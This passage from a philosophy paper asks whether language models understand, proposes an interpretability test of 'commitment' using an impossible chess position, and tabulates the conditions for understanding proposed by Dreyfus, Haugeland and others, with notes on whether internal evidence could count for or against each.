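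This response assumes that something can be sensitive to what is relevant without caring about anything. Lemelin's reading of Haugeland implies that it can't, because what is relevant to a roofer depends on what she is trying to achieve and why she cares about it. If so, a model might only be imitating sensitivity to relevance. But a nurse can see what is relevant to a patient's goal without sharing that goal, although she does have concerns of her own.

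In practice, "concern" may become a name for whatever researchers haven't yet found. A holist can reduce this danger by saying in advance what would count as evidence. To test for commitment, researchers could give a model a chess position that is impossible under the rules and look for an internal state that represents the conflict. They could then test whether this state makes the model check the earlier moves, even when the user asks it to carry on. If it does, that would be good evidence that the model holds itself to a standard, but not that it has anything to lose.

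The table lists the conditions that these theories and Dreyfus and Haugeland propose. A finding counts for or against a condition if it helps to show whether a model meets it. Whether understanding requires the condition is a separate question.

| Proposed condition | Could an internal finding count for it? | Could an internal finding count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to pick out the thing, which the octopus lacks (Bender and Koller) | Partly, by showing how a model connects words with images, but a direct test is better | Partly, but failure on a direct test is better evidence |
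| The right relations among concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Yes, if changing the hammer state changes what the model concludes about nails | Yes, if the states do not affect one another as the concepts should |
| A structure that matches the world (Søgaard) | Yes, if the match is better than simple word counts provide | Yes, if a careful search finds no such match |
| A causal history that gives a state its function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Partly, by showing that the model uses the state; the history needs other evidence | Yes, if the state has no effect on anything the model does |
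| Membership of a speech community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Only if membership requires a particular intention | Only if membership requires a particular intention |
| An intention to express one meaning and not another (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Yes, if a distinct state explains which meaning the model goes on to use, though its content may remain in dispute | Yes, if nothing inside the model distinguishes the two meanings |
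| A grasp of connections, facts and principles (Beckmann and Queloz) | Yes, if the model uses a mechanism that unifies many cases | Yes, if it relies on memorised answers or unrelated shortcuts |
| Sensitivity to what is relevant (Dreyfus) | Yes, if changing the purpose inside the model changes which facts it uses | Yes, if the purpose is present but has no effect |
| Skills that are not representations (Dreyfus) | Only if dispositions in the weights can count as skills | Not if the holist rules out internal evidence in advance |
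| Commitment to getting things right (Haugeland) | Partly, if detecting a conflict makes the model check its work | Partly, if it detects the conflict and carries on regardless |
| Having something at stake (Haugeland) | Only with an agreed account of what being at stake would look like inside a model | Only with the same account |
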